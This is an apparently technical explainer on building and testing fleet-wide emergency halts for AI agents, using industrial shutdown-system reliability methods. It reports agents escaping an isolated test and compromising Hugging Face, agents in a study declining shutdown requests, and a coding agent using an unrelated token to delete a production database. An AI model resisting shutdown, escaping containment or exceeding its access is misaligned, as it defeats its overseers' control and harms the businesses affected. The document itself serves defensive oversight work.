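# Engineering fleet-wide emergency halts for deployed AI agents

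## What a fleet-wide halt is and what a shutdown layer is

A fleet-wide halt is an action that stops many AI agents at once. An AI agent is a system that uses a language model and tools, such as a web browser, a database or a payment service, to carry out tasks with little human involvement between steps. Companies run large numbers of these agents. The agents in a *fleet* share a model, software, credentials or an operator, so one fault in the shared part can affect all of them. A *halt* stops agents from having further effects on the world, though the model itself may keep running.

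In public debate, this is usually called an "AI kill switch". *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), notes that emergency shutdown systems are already standard in industrial safety. The need for them in AI became concrete in July 2026. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts how some 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be kept apart during a test found a way to communicate and reached the open internet, where 700 of them compromised the infrastructure of the AI platform Hugging Face.

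Any emergency stop, in a refinery or in software, raises the same practical questions: whether it will work when someone needs it, what it leaves half-done, and whether anyone will trigger it.

### The parts of an agent

An agent has four parts. The *model* takes in text and produces text. The *agent software* sends the model its task, reads the output, carries out whatever action it specifies, and returns the result to the model for the next step. The *tools* are the outside services the software acts on. The *credentials* are the passwords and digital keys that give the software access to those services.

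Suppose a company runs 500 agents that pay its suppliers' invoices. For each invoice, the software gives the document to the model, which returns a payee and an amount as text. The bank moves the money only after the software calls it with the company's key. Perez makes the same point with an email, where the model produces a request and sending depends on the program that holds the account.

A halt can act on the model or on the agent software that carries out its instructions. The agent software is conventional, so someone can stop it by revoking a key, closing an account or cutting a connection, whatever the model produces. Stopping only the model may come too late, because the software may already hold instructions that it has not yet carried out.

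### Where a halt can act

Feldgoise and colleagues sort kill switches by "intervention level", from the hardware and physical infrastructure an AI system runs on to the software and communications it acts through. Each level has one or more "intervention owners", the parties with the technical control to carry out a shutdown order. The owner need not be the company that developed the model. Actions at every level range from narrow to broad. For example, a network owner can block one address or disconnect many, and an infrastructure owner can shut down one chip or an entire data center.

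Perez uses a slightly different division, with six halt sites, and identifies who typically controls each. In the table, "deployer" means the company that puts the agents to work.

| Halt site | Usual controller, according to Perez | From narrow to broad | What a halt there misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Model provider | One customer's access, up to everyone's | Instructions already issued |
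| Interfaces to tools and services | Deployer | One request, up to a company's whole account | The software may retry, use another tool or find another route |
| The server that runs the agent software | Deployer or cloud operator | One running copy, up to all of them | The software can start again elsewhere |
| The servers that run the model | Model provider | One server, up to all of them | The agent software, with tool calls already issued |
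| The chips | Chip maker or regulator | One chip, up to a whole class of chips | Chips already in use, since export controls govern purchase and not operation |
| The power supply | Utility or data center | One machine, up to a data center | Effects elsewhere; the cut may also corrupt the logs |

Halting agents at a single site does not stop everything. The July incident also revealed a site missing from Perez's list, the channel through which the agents communicated, which in that case was a shared store of software components. This site matters only for groups of agents. Hugging Face, the victim of the intrusion and not one of the parties in the table, detected it and shut it out without knowing whose agents were involved.

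The broader the action, the more unrelated work it disrupts, so Feldgoise and colleagues recommend that whoever orders a stop look for the least disruptive mechanism, or combination of mechanisms, that will end the incident. That requires knowing where the incident originates, who owns the right mechanism, how to reach them and how to verify the result. A narrow mechanism must also exist. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, as Perez describes.

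Blocking credentials allows some of the finest control over what is halted. The software company MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can halt a single request, a session, one agent or a whole company account by blocking the credentials the agent needs, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. Cutting electricity allows some of the coarsest control. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, interviewed in Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?*, considers a local cutoff technically trivial ("You literally unplug a cable") and a global one almost impossible. Even a local cutoff is harder when the authorities must act from outside the building. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) notes that on-site backup power kept data centers running in two recent events that severed their grid connection, and that officials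 might struggle to find out where the agent is running.

### A shutdown layer, from a fuel tank to a fleet

A storage tank is a simple example of the industrial counterpart. In normal operation, a gauge measures the liquid level, and a control system or an operator manages the filling. If that arrangement fails, the tank overflows, so a second system detects when the level is too high and stops the filling automatically. *A systemic approach to storage tank overfill protection*, from PI Process Instrumentation, lists this system's parts as a level instrument, a logic solver and final control elements. The level instrument is the sensor, and the logic solver compares its reading with a set limit. Once the level passes that limit, the logic solver operates the *final element*, which stops the filling. This can be a valve that closes the feed line or, in the example in Process Industry Informer's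 *Moore Industries Technical White Paper Explains the Use of Logic Solvers*, a device that isolates the pump.

The sensor, logic and final element together form a *shutdown layer*, which process engineers call a safety instrumented system. Unlike the rest of the plant's automation, it has no other job. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE, 2015) describes the ordinary control system as there to keep the plant running and optimize profits, and the shutdown layer as there to interrupt it. The two should share no components. On a tank, for example, the everyday gauge and the high-level alarm need separate sensors, as the trade magazine Hydrocarbon Processing explains. If one sensor serves both and sticks at half full, the same fault keeps the pumps running and the alarm silent, because the tank appears to have room.

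The invoice agents can have the same three parts. Suppose a software update makes every agent pay each invoice twice. The sensor could be a count of duplicate payments, taken from the bank's records rather than the agents' own logs. The logic could be a rule that triggers a halt after more than twenty duplicates in ten minutes, running on a machine that the agents cannot alter. The final element could be revoking the payment key. If the count came from the agents' logs, an update that also broke the logging could hide the duplicates from the shutdown layer, which is the same weakness as in the tank with one sensor.

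The shutdown layer is one of several protections in a plant. In the sequence that AIChE gives for a reactor, the control system comes first, then an operator who responds to an alarm, then the automatic shutdown, and finally the means of limiting damage, such as relief valves, containment walls and the emergency services. Axios reports that at OpenAI, an AI monitor reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff, who must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This corresponds to the operator responding to an alarm, the layer before automatic shutdown. OpenAI's stated goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

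### How engineers describe success and failure

A *demand* is a situation in which the shutdown layer is needed, such as when the liquid is about to overflow or the agents have begun paying twice. A *trip* is an activation of the layer, and a *spurious trip* is a trip without a demand. A spurious trip can happen when a faulty sensor reports that a half-empty tank is full, or when a monitor flags normal month-end payments as duplicates.

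The opposite error is harder to notice. A shutdown valve may stand open for years, and daily operation will not reveal whether it has rusted in place. This is a *hidden failure*, which engineers call a "dangerous undetected failure": a fault that would keep the layer from working but shows up only when the layer is tested or needed. AIChE describes the typical form in a sensor, where the device has failed but its output remains within the normal range and its built-in diagnostics do not catch the problem. In a fleet, the script that revokes the payment keys may have lost its own access rights in a reorganisation months ago, and nobody would know until they ran it.

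A *proof test* is a periodic test meant to find such faults before a demand occurs. The tank's operator simulates a high level and checks that the valve closes. For the agents, the company would trigger the halt on a schedule and confirm with the bank that no payment went through afterwards. A test that only checked that the revocation command was sent would leave the final element untested. Hidden failures accumulate between tests, which raises the *probability of failure on demand* (PFD), the chance that the layer does not work when it is needed. The next section shows how to calculate it.

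Adding a second sensor or a second valve lowers that probability, unless one cause disables both. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure* and measure it with a *beta factor*, the share of a component's failures that also affect its redundant partners. For example, residue from the same liquid can foul two identical level sensors in the same month. *How Logic Solvers Can Cut Costs & Simplify Your Tank Overfill Protection* therefore recommends sensors that work on different physical principles. Two monitors built on the same language model can likewise fail together.

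Finally, a trip has to leave the system in a *safe state*, a condition in which the stopped system does no harm and can be left as it is. For the tank, this is a closed valve and a still liquid. The invoice agents have no such obvious safe state. If the halt arrives after the bank has paid but before the software has marked the invoice as paid, the system is in a *partial state*, with some steps done and others not. Whoever restarts the agents may then pay the invoice a second time. Correcting this requires *compensation*, a later action, such as a refund, that undoes or offsets a completed step. In Perez's account, whether a halted agent system has reached a safe state depends on which sites the halt affected and what the operator preserved at each.

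### Three kinds of stop

The international standard IEC 60204-1, on the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories based on how abruptly a machine stops.

A Category 0 stop removes power immediately. Schneider Electric calls it an uncontrolled stop because nothing controls how the machine comes to rest. For agents, this means revoking every key at once or killing every running copy of the software. This is quick and doesn't depend on the agents' cooperation, but it will interrupt some of them between two steps of a task.

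Category 1 is a controlled stop followed by removal of power. The motors keep their supply long enough to brake, and then lose it. The invoice software would accept no new work, let each agent complete and record its current payment, and then lose its keys. The controlled stop relies on the same software that may be at fault, so the software should lose its keys after a fixed delay, whether or not the agents have reported that they are finished.

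Category 2 is a controlled stop with power kept on. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* describes a robot arm in this state as standing still with its drives energised. The equivalent for an agent is a pause, in which the software stops acting on the model's output but memory, connections and keys all remain valid, so work can resume in a moment. wenglor's *Stop Category* permits categories 0 and 1 in the event of danger, but not category 2, which it reserves for changes of operating mode. Applied to agents, the same rule would exclude a control panel's "pause" as an emergency stop unless something outside the agent software also withdraws access.

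The choice between the two emergency categories depends on what the fleet is doing. If agents are making payments and each one loses money, an abrupt stop is probably better, even though it leaves untidy records. If agents are halfway through moving a hospital's database, taking a minute to stop them in a controlled way may prevent more harm than it allows.

### Where the comparison is weak

Agents in a fleet are copies of one another, whereas two valves of the same make differ in age, wear and position and usually fail at different times. If five hundred agents run the same model and software, they all have the same flaw from the start, and an input that misleads one is likely to mislead every other agent that receives it. Reliability figures that treat units as partly independent will therefore overstate the fleet's reliability. The sameness is also useful, because a flaw found in one copy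 is present in all of them, and revoking a single key can stop every agent that depends on it.

Agents are also easier to pause than a refinery, which holds material that is hot, under pressure or in mid-reaction. Perez stresses that halting a refinery abruptly can cause the release that the halt should prevent. Agent software can write its state to disk and continue the next day. Operators can therefore run proof tests often and worry less about spurious trips, at least where the agents' work can wait. Even so, reservations can lapse and suppliers can go unpaid during a pause.

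The biggest difference is that agents may react to the halt. Some reactions need no motive, since programmers make ordinary software robust by having it retry a failed call or switch to another tool. But the model can also respond to the stop itself. *ShutdownMod* (2026) inserts shutdown requests into recorded agent tasks, and the reasons agents gave for not complying included the priority of the task and doubts about the authority behind the request. Plant engineers have faced an opponent inside the shutdown layer only when people put one there. In 2017, for example, investigators found malware in a Saudi petrochemical plant that could reprogram the safety controllers. Perez notes that it was discovered because it accidentally shut the plant down. The classical failure rates cover faults such as stuck valves and drifting sensors, but not a process that works against its own shutdown.

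## Calculating how often a halt will fail

Suppose a company runs 10,000 agents that order supplies. A monitor counts the orders, a rule compares the count with a limit, and a script can halt the agents by revoking their purchasing keys. This chain is a *halt path*. Suppose also that about once in ten years, something in the path breaks without anyone noticing, perhaps because a certificate expires or the script loses an access right. From this illustrative rate of 0.1 hidden failures a year and the interval between proof tests, engineers can estimate the path's probability of failure on demand (PFD).

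### One halt path

A path that has just passed a complete test works, so the chance that it is broken starts at zero and rises until the next test. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, a set of lecture slides, treat hidden failures as arriving at a constant rate λ. The chance that one has occurred by time t is then 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt as long as λt is small. If the company tests the path at intervals of τ and repairs whatever it finds, the chance climbs in a nearly straight line from 0 to λτ, drops back to 0 and climbs again. An emergency can come at any point on that line, so the average is half the peak:

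PFD ≈ λτ / 2

With yearly tests, the PFD is 0.1 × 1 / 2 = 0.05, so the halt fails in one emergency out of 20. With monthly tests, it is about 0.004, or one in 240. The path breaks equally often in both cases, but the company finds out sooner with monthly tests. The PFD is also the share of time that the halt is broken without the company knowing, which at 0.05 is about 18 days a year. When a yearly test finds the path broken, the path has been broken for six months on average.

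The rate of 0.1 covers the whole path. Engineers usually calculate a PFD for each of the sensor, the logic and the final element, then add the three. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) does this for a system that protects a pipeline from high pressure, with three sensors, duplicated logic and two valves. The valves account for about 80% of the total and the logic for less than 0.2%. If halt paths are similar, a company gains more from testing key revocation than from refining the rule that triggers it.

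### Safety integrity levels

Two standards from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) set targets for the PFD at four *safety integrity levels* (SILs). IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in general, and IEC 61511 covers process plants. The risk reduction factor in the table is 1 divided by the PFD.

| Level | Average PFD | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
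| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

The purchasing company's halt path falls in the SIL 1 band with yearly tests and the SIL 2 band with monthly tests. To qualify for either level, it must meet the standards' requirements for redundancy, software and management as well as the PFD limit. IEC 61511 (IEC, 2003) advises plants to avoid single functions that need SIL 4, because such performance is hard to achieve and maintain.

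Under the same edition, a plant must assume that its ordinary control system reduces risk by a factor of less than 10, unless that system meets the safety standard itself. A stop command that depends on the agents' own software resembles that control system, so by the same rule the company should expect the command to fail in more than one emergency out of ten.

These bands are for a shutdown layer that a plant needs no more than about once a year. If the purchasing company had to halt its agents ten times a year, a PFD of 0.05 would give one failed halt every two years. That overestimates the failures, because the path breaks only once in ten years and the first failed halt would expose the fault. For frequent use, IEC counts dangerous failures per hour instead. The example path has about 0.000011 per hour, slightly too many for even the lowest band.

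### Two paths and their shared causes

The company could add a second path, in which a separate monitor prompts the payment provider to refuse the agents' orders. The halt now fails only if both paths are broken. If they break independently and at the same rate, the chance of this at time t is (λt)², and the average over the interval is:

PFD ≈ (λτ)² / 3

With yearly tests, the probability that both paths are broken is 0.0033. Squaring the single-path probability of 0.05 would give 0.0025, which is too low because both paths are most likely to be broken at the same point in the year, just before the test. Lundteigen and Rausand therefore recommend staggering the tests. Testing the two paths six months apart lowers the probability to 0.0021.

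A share of failures, the beta factor β, breaks both paths at once. Lundteigen and Rausand handle them by adding an imaginary component to the calculation, which fails at the rate βλ and takes both paths with it. Only the remaining failures count as independent:

PFD ≈ ((1 − β)λτ)² / 3 + βλτ / 2

With a beta factor of 10%, independent failures contribute 0.0027 to the PFD and shared failures contribute 0.005, for a total of about 0.0077. Shared failures account for about two-thirds of the PFD, even though they are a tenth of all failures. In an example from Lundteigen and Rausand where two of three sensors must work, they account for about 87%.

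| Arrangement | PFD, tested yearly | PFD, tested monthly |
|---|---|---|
| One path | 0.05 | 0.0042 |
| Two paths, fully independent | 0.0033 | 0.000023 |
| Two paths, beta factor 10% | 0.0077 | 0.00043 |

In the table, one path tested monthly does better than two realistic paths tested yearly. The beta factor also limits how much redundancy helps. At 10%, a second path can lower the PFD at most tenfold, however often the company tests. A third path of the same kind would not reduce the failures that the paths share, so making the two paths more different is likely to help more than adding another copy.

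The 61508 Association uses 10% for sensors and valves in its first calculation but notes that engineers often adopt the most cautious values without evaluating their own equipment. Measured values have to come from field records.

### Tests that miss some faults

All these figures assume that a test finds every fault. The share of faults that a test finds is its *proof test coverage*. The 61508 Association calculates this for a shutdown valve by listing the ways such valves fail. A test that strokes, times and visually inspects the valve covers slow closing, failure to close, structural defects and miscellaneous faults. It does not reveal internal leakage, which makes up 15% of failures, so its coverage is 85%.

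Faults that the test misses remain until someone replaces the equipment or examines it completely. With c for the coverage and T for the time between these complete overhauls, Yokogawa's *Effects on PFDavg due to changes during the operational lifetime* gives the PFD of a single component as:

PFD ≈ cλτ / 2 + (1 − c)λT / 2

Suppose the purchasing company's monthly test revokes the key of one spare agent. This would reveal an expired certificate, but not a key service that fails under 10,000 simultaneous revocations. If the test detects 85% of faults and the company halts the whole fleet only once every five years, the PFD is about 0.041, ten times the figure for a perfect monthly test. Testing the spare agent weekly would only lower the PFD to 0.038, while halting the whole fleet yearly would lower it to 0.011.

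The 61508 Association first calculates a risk reduction factor of 777 for its pressure system. Allowing for imperfect coverage and correcting the beta factors lowers this to 295. Both figures are in the SIL 2 band, but a system with the lower factor would fail more than twice as often.

Repairs add periods when the halt is known not to work. Lundteigen and Rausand calculate the effect for two redundant components that each fail about once a century. Hidden failures contribute 0.000026 to the PFD. If the operator disconnects both components for a month whenever one needs repair, the repairs contribute 0.0015, nearly 60 times as much. For the purchasing agents, a month without a working halt after each failure would add about 0.008, twice the PFD of the path with monthly tests.

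When a plant finds a fault in a shutdown layer that has no backup, IEC requires the plant either to move to a safe state or to repair the fault within a set time. During the repair, other measures must reduce the risk by at least as much as the layer did. Until its halt works again, the purchasing company could pause its agents or have a person approve each order.

### What is different about a fleet

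When halt paths are redundant, only one has to work. But a fleet-wide halt is complete only if all 10,000 agents stop, so it is much more likely to fail than a halt of a single agent.

Suppose the revocation works, but each of the 10,000 agents has an independent 0.1% chance of missing it, perhaps because the agent is restarting at that moment or holds a stored copy of its key. On average, ten agents will keep running. The chance that the first attempt stops every agent is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000.

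Now suppose instead that a single fault, also with a probability of 0.1%, can make every agent miss the halt. On average, 999 out of 1,000 halts stop the whole fleet and one leaves all 10,000 agents running. The average number still running is ten in both cases, so engineers cannot use it to distinguish a small, routine problem from a rare disaster.

Independent misses and shared faults also need different remedies. If a second revocation missed agents independently of the first, it would leave a single agent running in about one halt out of 100. To send a second revocation, the company needs a way to repeat the command and a list of agents that it can check against the payment provider's records. Repeating the command doesn't help with a shared fault, because the company can only get around that by using a different path.

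Rare shared faults are also much harder to rule out by testing. If a company halts 3,000 agents in one exercise and none misses the command, it can be 95% confident that the individual rate is below 0.1%, provided misses are independent. For a shared fault, the same exercise is a single trial. To be equally confident that a shared fault occurs in fewer than 0.1% of halts, the company would need about 3,000 separate exercises, or 58 years of weekly tests. It therefore has to look for shared faults in the design, by checking what the paths have in common.

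### What independence requires

For the purchasing fleet, two independent paths would have to differ in at least six respects.

| What to separate | How one fault could disable both paths | A separate arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | A logging error hides the orders from both monitors | One monitor reads the agents' logs, the other the payment provider's records |
| Logic | The same faulty update reaches both triggers | Different programs on different machines |
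| Credentials | An administrator's account expires, and both scripts use it | Two accounts, neither within the agents' reach |
| Cloud account | The provider suspends the account that runs both paths | The second path runs with another provider |
| Staff | The only person who knows the procedure is away, or makes the same mistake in both paths | Different people maintain and test each path |
| Model family | The same input misleads both AI monitors | A model from another developer, or a fixed rule |

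IEC asks plants to consider independence, diversity and physical separation, both among the protections and between the protections and the ordinary controls. One of its examples of a shared failure is a deposit that plugs both a relief valve and the shutdown layer's sensors. IEC also calls for a manual control, such as a push button, that operates the final elements without going through the logic. The purchasing company's equivalent is a person with the authority to phone the payment provider and freeze the account, even if every monitor is down. IEC requires the assessment team to include at least one senior person from outside the design project.

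A monitor from a different model family helps only if it makes different mistakes, and monitors from separate developers can still err on the same inputs. The 2003 standard avoids this problem in one case by prohibiting artificial intelligence in programmable logic devices that a plant chooses for a SIL 2 function based on their past use. A halt path could follow the same principle by letting either a model that examines the agents' behavior or a fixed rule, such as a spending limit, trigger the halt.

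The cloud account is easy to overlook. *Incident Report* (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026) describes an outage at Railway, which hosts other companies' software, after Google Cloud wrongly suspended its account on May 19, 2026. Railway used its own machines, Amazon's cloud and Google's, with redundant connections between them, and had tested the loss of several machines at once. However, the routing tables for incoming traffic came from a service in the Google account. When the stored copies expired, customers' programs became unreachable on all three infrastructures.

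Google restored access to the account within minutes, but the disks, machines and network each needed separate recovery, and the outage lasted about eight hours. Programs on Railway's own machines and at Amazon kept running throughout, but their owners could not log in to the dashboard for much of that time. An agent among those programs might have kept placing orders while its owner had no way to stop it from the dashboard. A company that had counted its halt paths by infrastructure would have found three, but all three depended on the Google account.

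### The time budget

A halt that comes too late also counts as a failure. Engineers call the time available the *process safety time*. EEMUA's *Process Safety Time*, citing IEC 61508, defines it as the period between a failure in the process or its controls and the hazardous event that would follow if the safety function did not act. According to IET's *SIF Response Time Calculations* (2026), the standards require the shutdown layer to respond within that period.

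*Specifying SIF Response Time* (Dearden, 2022) measures the time available to respond from when the process reaches the trip point, because the moment of the original failure may be unknown. The sensor, the logic and the final element must together respond within that time, and by a common rule of thumb they should use less than half of it. For agents, the three parts are detection, decision and propagation, which is the time the command needs to take effect everywhere.

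Suppose the purchasing agents begin ordering everything twice, and suppliers ship two hours after an order. The monitor takes 5 minutes to report the duplicates, and the manager on duty takes 10 to decide. Revoking the keys prevents new logins, but the agents' current sessions stay valid for up to an hour. The worst-case total of 75 minutes fits within the two hours but breaks the rule of thumb. Hurrying the manager would save a few minutes at most, while limiting sessions to 15 minutes would cut the total to 30.

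In plants, the margin allows for aging, as valves stick and sensors slow down. Dearden calculates that the 50% rule leaves room for the response time to grow by about 7% a year over ten years, a rate that would already raise doubts about the design. In a fleet, the response slows as the number of agents grows. If the company revokes keys one at a time and its fleet doubles in a year, revocation takes twice as long, and a response that once took half the available time could take all of it. Outside services may also limit how fast a company can act on many agents at once. As Railway recovered from its outage, GitHub restricted the burst of requests from Railway's systems, which blocked some logins and builds.

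In some cases, no halt could be fast enough. On April 24, 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes reservation software for car rental businesses. Crane gives the founder's account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, hit a credential problem while working in a test environment. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, which hosted the database. The deletion took one request and nine seconds, and the backups were in the same volume.

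Under the 50% rule, detection, decision and propagation would have had to fit into four and a half seconds. Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, which is quick for a person, but ten minutes is more than 60 times as long as the nine-second deletion. Even an instant halt of the agent would probably have come too late, because the deletion no longer depended on the agent once Railway had accepted the request. The last useful moment to intervene was before the request, perhaps when the agent took a token from a file unrelated to its task.

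Two safeguards applied before the request. Cursor's own instructions and PocketOS's project rules both told the agent not to take destructive steps on its own initiative. Crane writes that both failed simultaneously. This is a common-cause failure because both were written instructions that relied on the same model to follow them.

A few days later, the software company ServiceNow used the case to promote its product. *Your company's AI could delete everything in 9 seconds* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a stage demonstration in which an alert appeared and one press of a button revoked an agent's permissions. Pressing a button after an alert would not have saved this database. ServiceNow also checks permissions on each action that passes through its system, which could in principle block a deletion before it starts. But the PocketOS agent sent its request straight to Railway, so a check elsewhere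 would have missed it.

Railway lengthened the time available to stop a deletion. Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that deletions through the company's website already took effect only after 48 hours, while deletions through its API were immediate. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both. Even half that delay, a full day, is enough for a person to notice and cancel the deletion. Railway also recovered the data, although Crane had waited more than 30 hours without learning whether it could.

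The purchasing company could do the same by holding every order for an hour before sending it to the supplier. It would get its supplies an hour later, and its halt would have an extra hour to work.

### The objection that software has no failure rate

All the calculations so far depend on the failure rate λ, but there is a serious argument that software has no such rate. Metal parts wear out at times that look random but average out to a stable rate over many parts. Software does not wear out, and its failures are *systematic*, meaning that the same conditions produce the same failure until someone changes the design. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) argues that measuring the safety of software as if it failed randomly is "technically infeasible" and distracts from the design flaws that cause the failures. Khlaaf considers these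 methods even less suitable for AI and recommends analyzing the whole system under a defined set of operating conditions.

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) states that systematic failures cannot be statistically quantified because the events that lead to them are hard to predict. Omron's *What Does Software Safety Integrity Mean* reproduces the commission's explanation that meeting a target can generally be demonstrated numerically only for random hardware failures. Assessors instead judge software by how its developers specified, built and checked it. The commission still considers the numerical bands useful for comparing designs. Ladkin (2020) confirms in *What do we know about software reliability?* that IEC 61508 deliberately assigns no probabilities to systematic failures, and he calls the subject controversial. The standard instead gives each component a non-numerical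 rating, its *systematic capability*, for the level of safety function it can support.

This rating limits the credit for redundancy. According to Microchip's *Rationale*, two sufficiently independent components can together count for one level more than either alone, but designers may apply this increase only once. Two halt paths that each support SIL 2 would together support SIL 3 at most. The formula for two fully independent paths with monthly tests gives a failure probability of 0.000023, which is in the SIL 4 band. The more cautious one-level limit is the better guide for software.

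A rate of hidden failures is still somewhat useful for a halt path. The revocation script does not wear out, but it can stop working when certificates expire, administrators remove access rights, or a payment provider changes its interface. A company can count how often such changes break the path, but the resulting rate will hold only while the pace of change stays the same. Because breakages will cluster around updates and reorganizations, the company should test the halt after every significant change as well as on a schedule.

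Unlike ordinary software, an AI component can behave differently when it repeats the same task. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) evaluated 15 models, repeating tasks to measure consistency, and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. Repeated trials could also show how often an agent complies with a stop request or an AI monitor misses a duplicate order. These rates would apply only to conditions like those in the trials. Rabanser and colleagues exclude deliberate attacks from their measurements, but a halt may have to work during one.

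Khlaaf's objection is strongest for flaws that exist from the first day. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the halt path has a design flaw that blocks it whenever the whole fleet is busy, and that real emergencies happen only at such times. Tests with one idle agent will pass even if the flaw exists. The PFD is therefore at least 0.02, and the figure of 0.004 for monthly tests is too low by a factor of at least five. To lower the PFD, the company has to halt the entire fleet at a busy time and fix what fails, or add a second path without the same flaw.

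## Calculating the cost of an unnecessary halt

The purchasing company could make its halt very unlikely to miss an emergency by letting any alarm trigger it, but its agents would then often stop for no reason. Plant operators face the same choice. They estimate how often a shutdown layer will trip needlessly as well as how often it will fail, because a needless trip costs money and can make the plant less safe.

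### What counts as a spurious trip

Lundteigen and Rausand's *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips* distinguishes three events. In a *spurious operation*, one element of the shutdown layer activates without a demand, as when a single monitor raises a false alarm. In a *spurious trip*, enough elements activate for the layer to perform its function, so the script revokes the purchasing keys. In a *spurious shutdown*, the process itself stops, and the company orders nothing.

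The trip rate is the sum of the rates for the sensors, the logic and the final elements. Each part can trip the layer by failing internally or by moving to the safe state when it detects a fault in itself. The layer can also respond to a false demand, such as Lundteigen and Rausand's examples of sunlight that a detector mistakes for fire and a real flame from welding. A planned bulk purchase is like the welding flame because the surge in orders is real. A more accurate monitor would still report it, so the company has to enter the planned purchase into the monitors in advance.

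IEC 61508 classifies spurious activations as safe failures, but OREDA, a reliability database for the oil and gas industry, classifies them as critical because they stop production. According to The Petro Solutions' *What is the Spurious Trip?*, IEC 61511 requires engineers to specify a maximum spurious trip rate for each safety function.

### Why a needless trip is a safety problem

A spurious trip forces an unplanned shutdown and then a restart. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board cites an industry estimate that incidents occur five times more often during startup than in normal operation, and a 2010 study that found that half of refinery incidents occurred during startups, shutdowns and other infrequent events. Emerson's *Making Refinery Safety a Top Priority* gives a lower share, 20 to 30%, for periods that take up less than 10% of a refinery's time. Even on those figures,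 an incident is at least twice as likely in an hour of shutdown or startup as in an ordinary hour.

*The Hazards of Transient Operations* (Clarke, 2022) attributes 57% of major insurance losses in oil, gas and petrochemicals to operational failures. Of those, 63% happened during transitions such as startup, which is about 36% of all the losses. AIChE's *Process Safety Beacon* (2005) lists only three startup accidents among 38 major US incidents since 1998, but those three killed 22 people. None of these figures separates restarts after a spurious trip from planned restarts.

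AIChE attributes the danger of restarting a plant to vague instructions, staff who have rarely done it, valves in the wrong position, and pressure on tired people to resume production. Restarting the fleet of purchasing agents would involve similar problems. Some orders would be half recorded, few employees would have practiced the procedure, and thousands of agents might reconnect at once, as clients do when a cloud service recovers.

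A stopped system also needs watching. In 2002, a distillation column exploded at First Chemical in Mississippi, five weeks after the company had shut it down. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that steam had leaked through valves and kept heating the 1,200 gallons of chemical left inside.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses unplanned *scrams*, or rapid reactor shutdowns, as a safety indicator. NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024) sets limits of 3, 6 and 25 scrams per 7,000 hours of operation (about a year). The NRC chose the lowest limit so that about 95% of plants would meet it. It used risk models to set the other two at the scram rates that would raise the yearly chance of core damage by 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000.

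The count includes scrams that operators trigger by hand. Industry representatives warned that this could discourage operators from scramming a reactor when necessary. The NRC's *RIS 00-021* (2000) announced a six-month trial of a different indicator, but the NRC kept the original because the replacement would probably have missed some scrams. Clarke advises plants not to penalize operators who shut down a unit because the situation has become too unclear. The purchasing company could count needless halts to improve its monitors without penalizing whoever triggered them.

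### How false trips lead to bypasses

Staff who lose patience with false trips may disable the protection. *Using Process Historian Data to Understand and Assure Barriers* (Downes and Goteti, 2018) describes analyzers that Honeywell installed in pairs to detect leaks in heat exchangers. Either analyzer in a pair could trip the process. In five weeks, six analyzers caused 30 trips, and tests or inspections found no leak after any of them. Honeywell had to look for other safeguards.

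Many workplaces defeat safeguards that interrupt work. *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, from the German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV), surveyed 839 people, mostly safety professionals, between 2020 and 2022. They estimated that safeguards were out of action on 27% of machines, permanently on 10%. The total was 33% in companies where managers tolerated the practice and 23% where they did not. Workers usually defeated safeguards that slowed or blocked a task. These are estimates about machine guards, not measured responses to false trips, but a halt that keeps interrupting purchasing would create the same incentive to defeat it.

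Bypassing a safety device to avoid trips can cost far more than the trips themselves. In 2017, operators at a Dutch refinery bypassed an interlock that should have stopped a furnace's burners when the flow through the furnace was too low. According to AIChE's *An Interlock Bypass Bites Again* (2025), the furnace overheated and burned, and the unit was down for about a year.

Bypassing a halt adds to its PFD, as repairs do. If a manager switches off the purchasing company's halt for two days a year, its PFD with monthly tests rises from 0.004 to about 0.01. The interlocks on a group of Honeywell distillation columns were bypassed for less time, about 24 hours in three and a half years.

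### What a trip costs a plant

Most published figures come from companies that sell engineering or equipment. Burns & McDonnell's *Avoiding the Dreaded Shutdown* (2018) puts the cost of an unnecessary shutdown at hundreds of thousands of dollars. WIKA, which makes temperature sensors, estimates that stopping a hydrocracker, a refinery unit that breaks down heavy oil, can cost up to a million dollars a day.

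Ansari, Moonis and Sheikh (2021), in *Applying Process Safety Experiences and Lessons Learnt to Achieve Improvements*, calculate the cost of an unnecessary halt at a small oil facility that produces 5,000 barrels a day. A faulty level sensor stops it for three hours once every ten years. At $60 a barrel, each stop delays $37,500 of production, or $3,750 a year. The oil can still be sold later, so in their cautious case they count only a quarter of this, $938 a year, as a loss. Adding sensors and requiring two of three to agree costs $8,000, or $800 a year over ten years, so the extra sensors pay for themselves even at a facility this small.

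### Requiring detectors to agree

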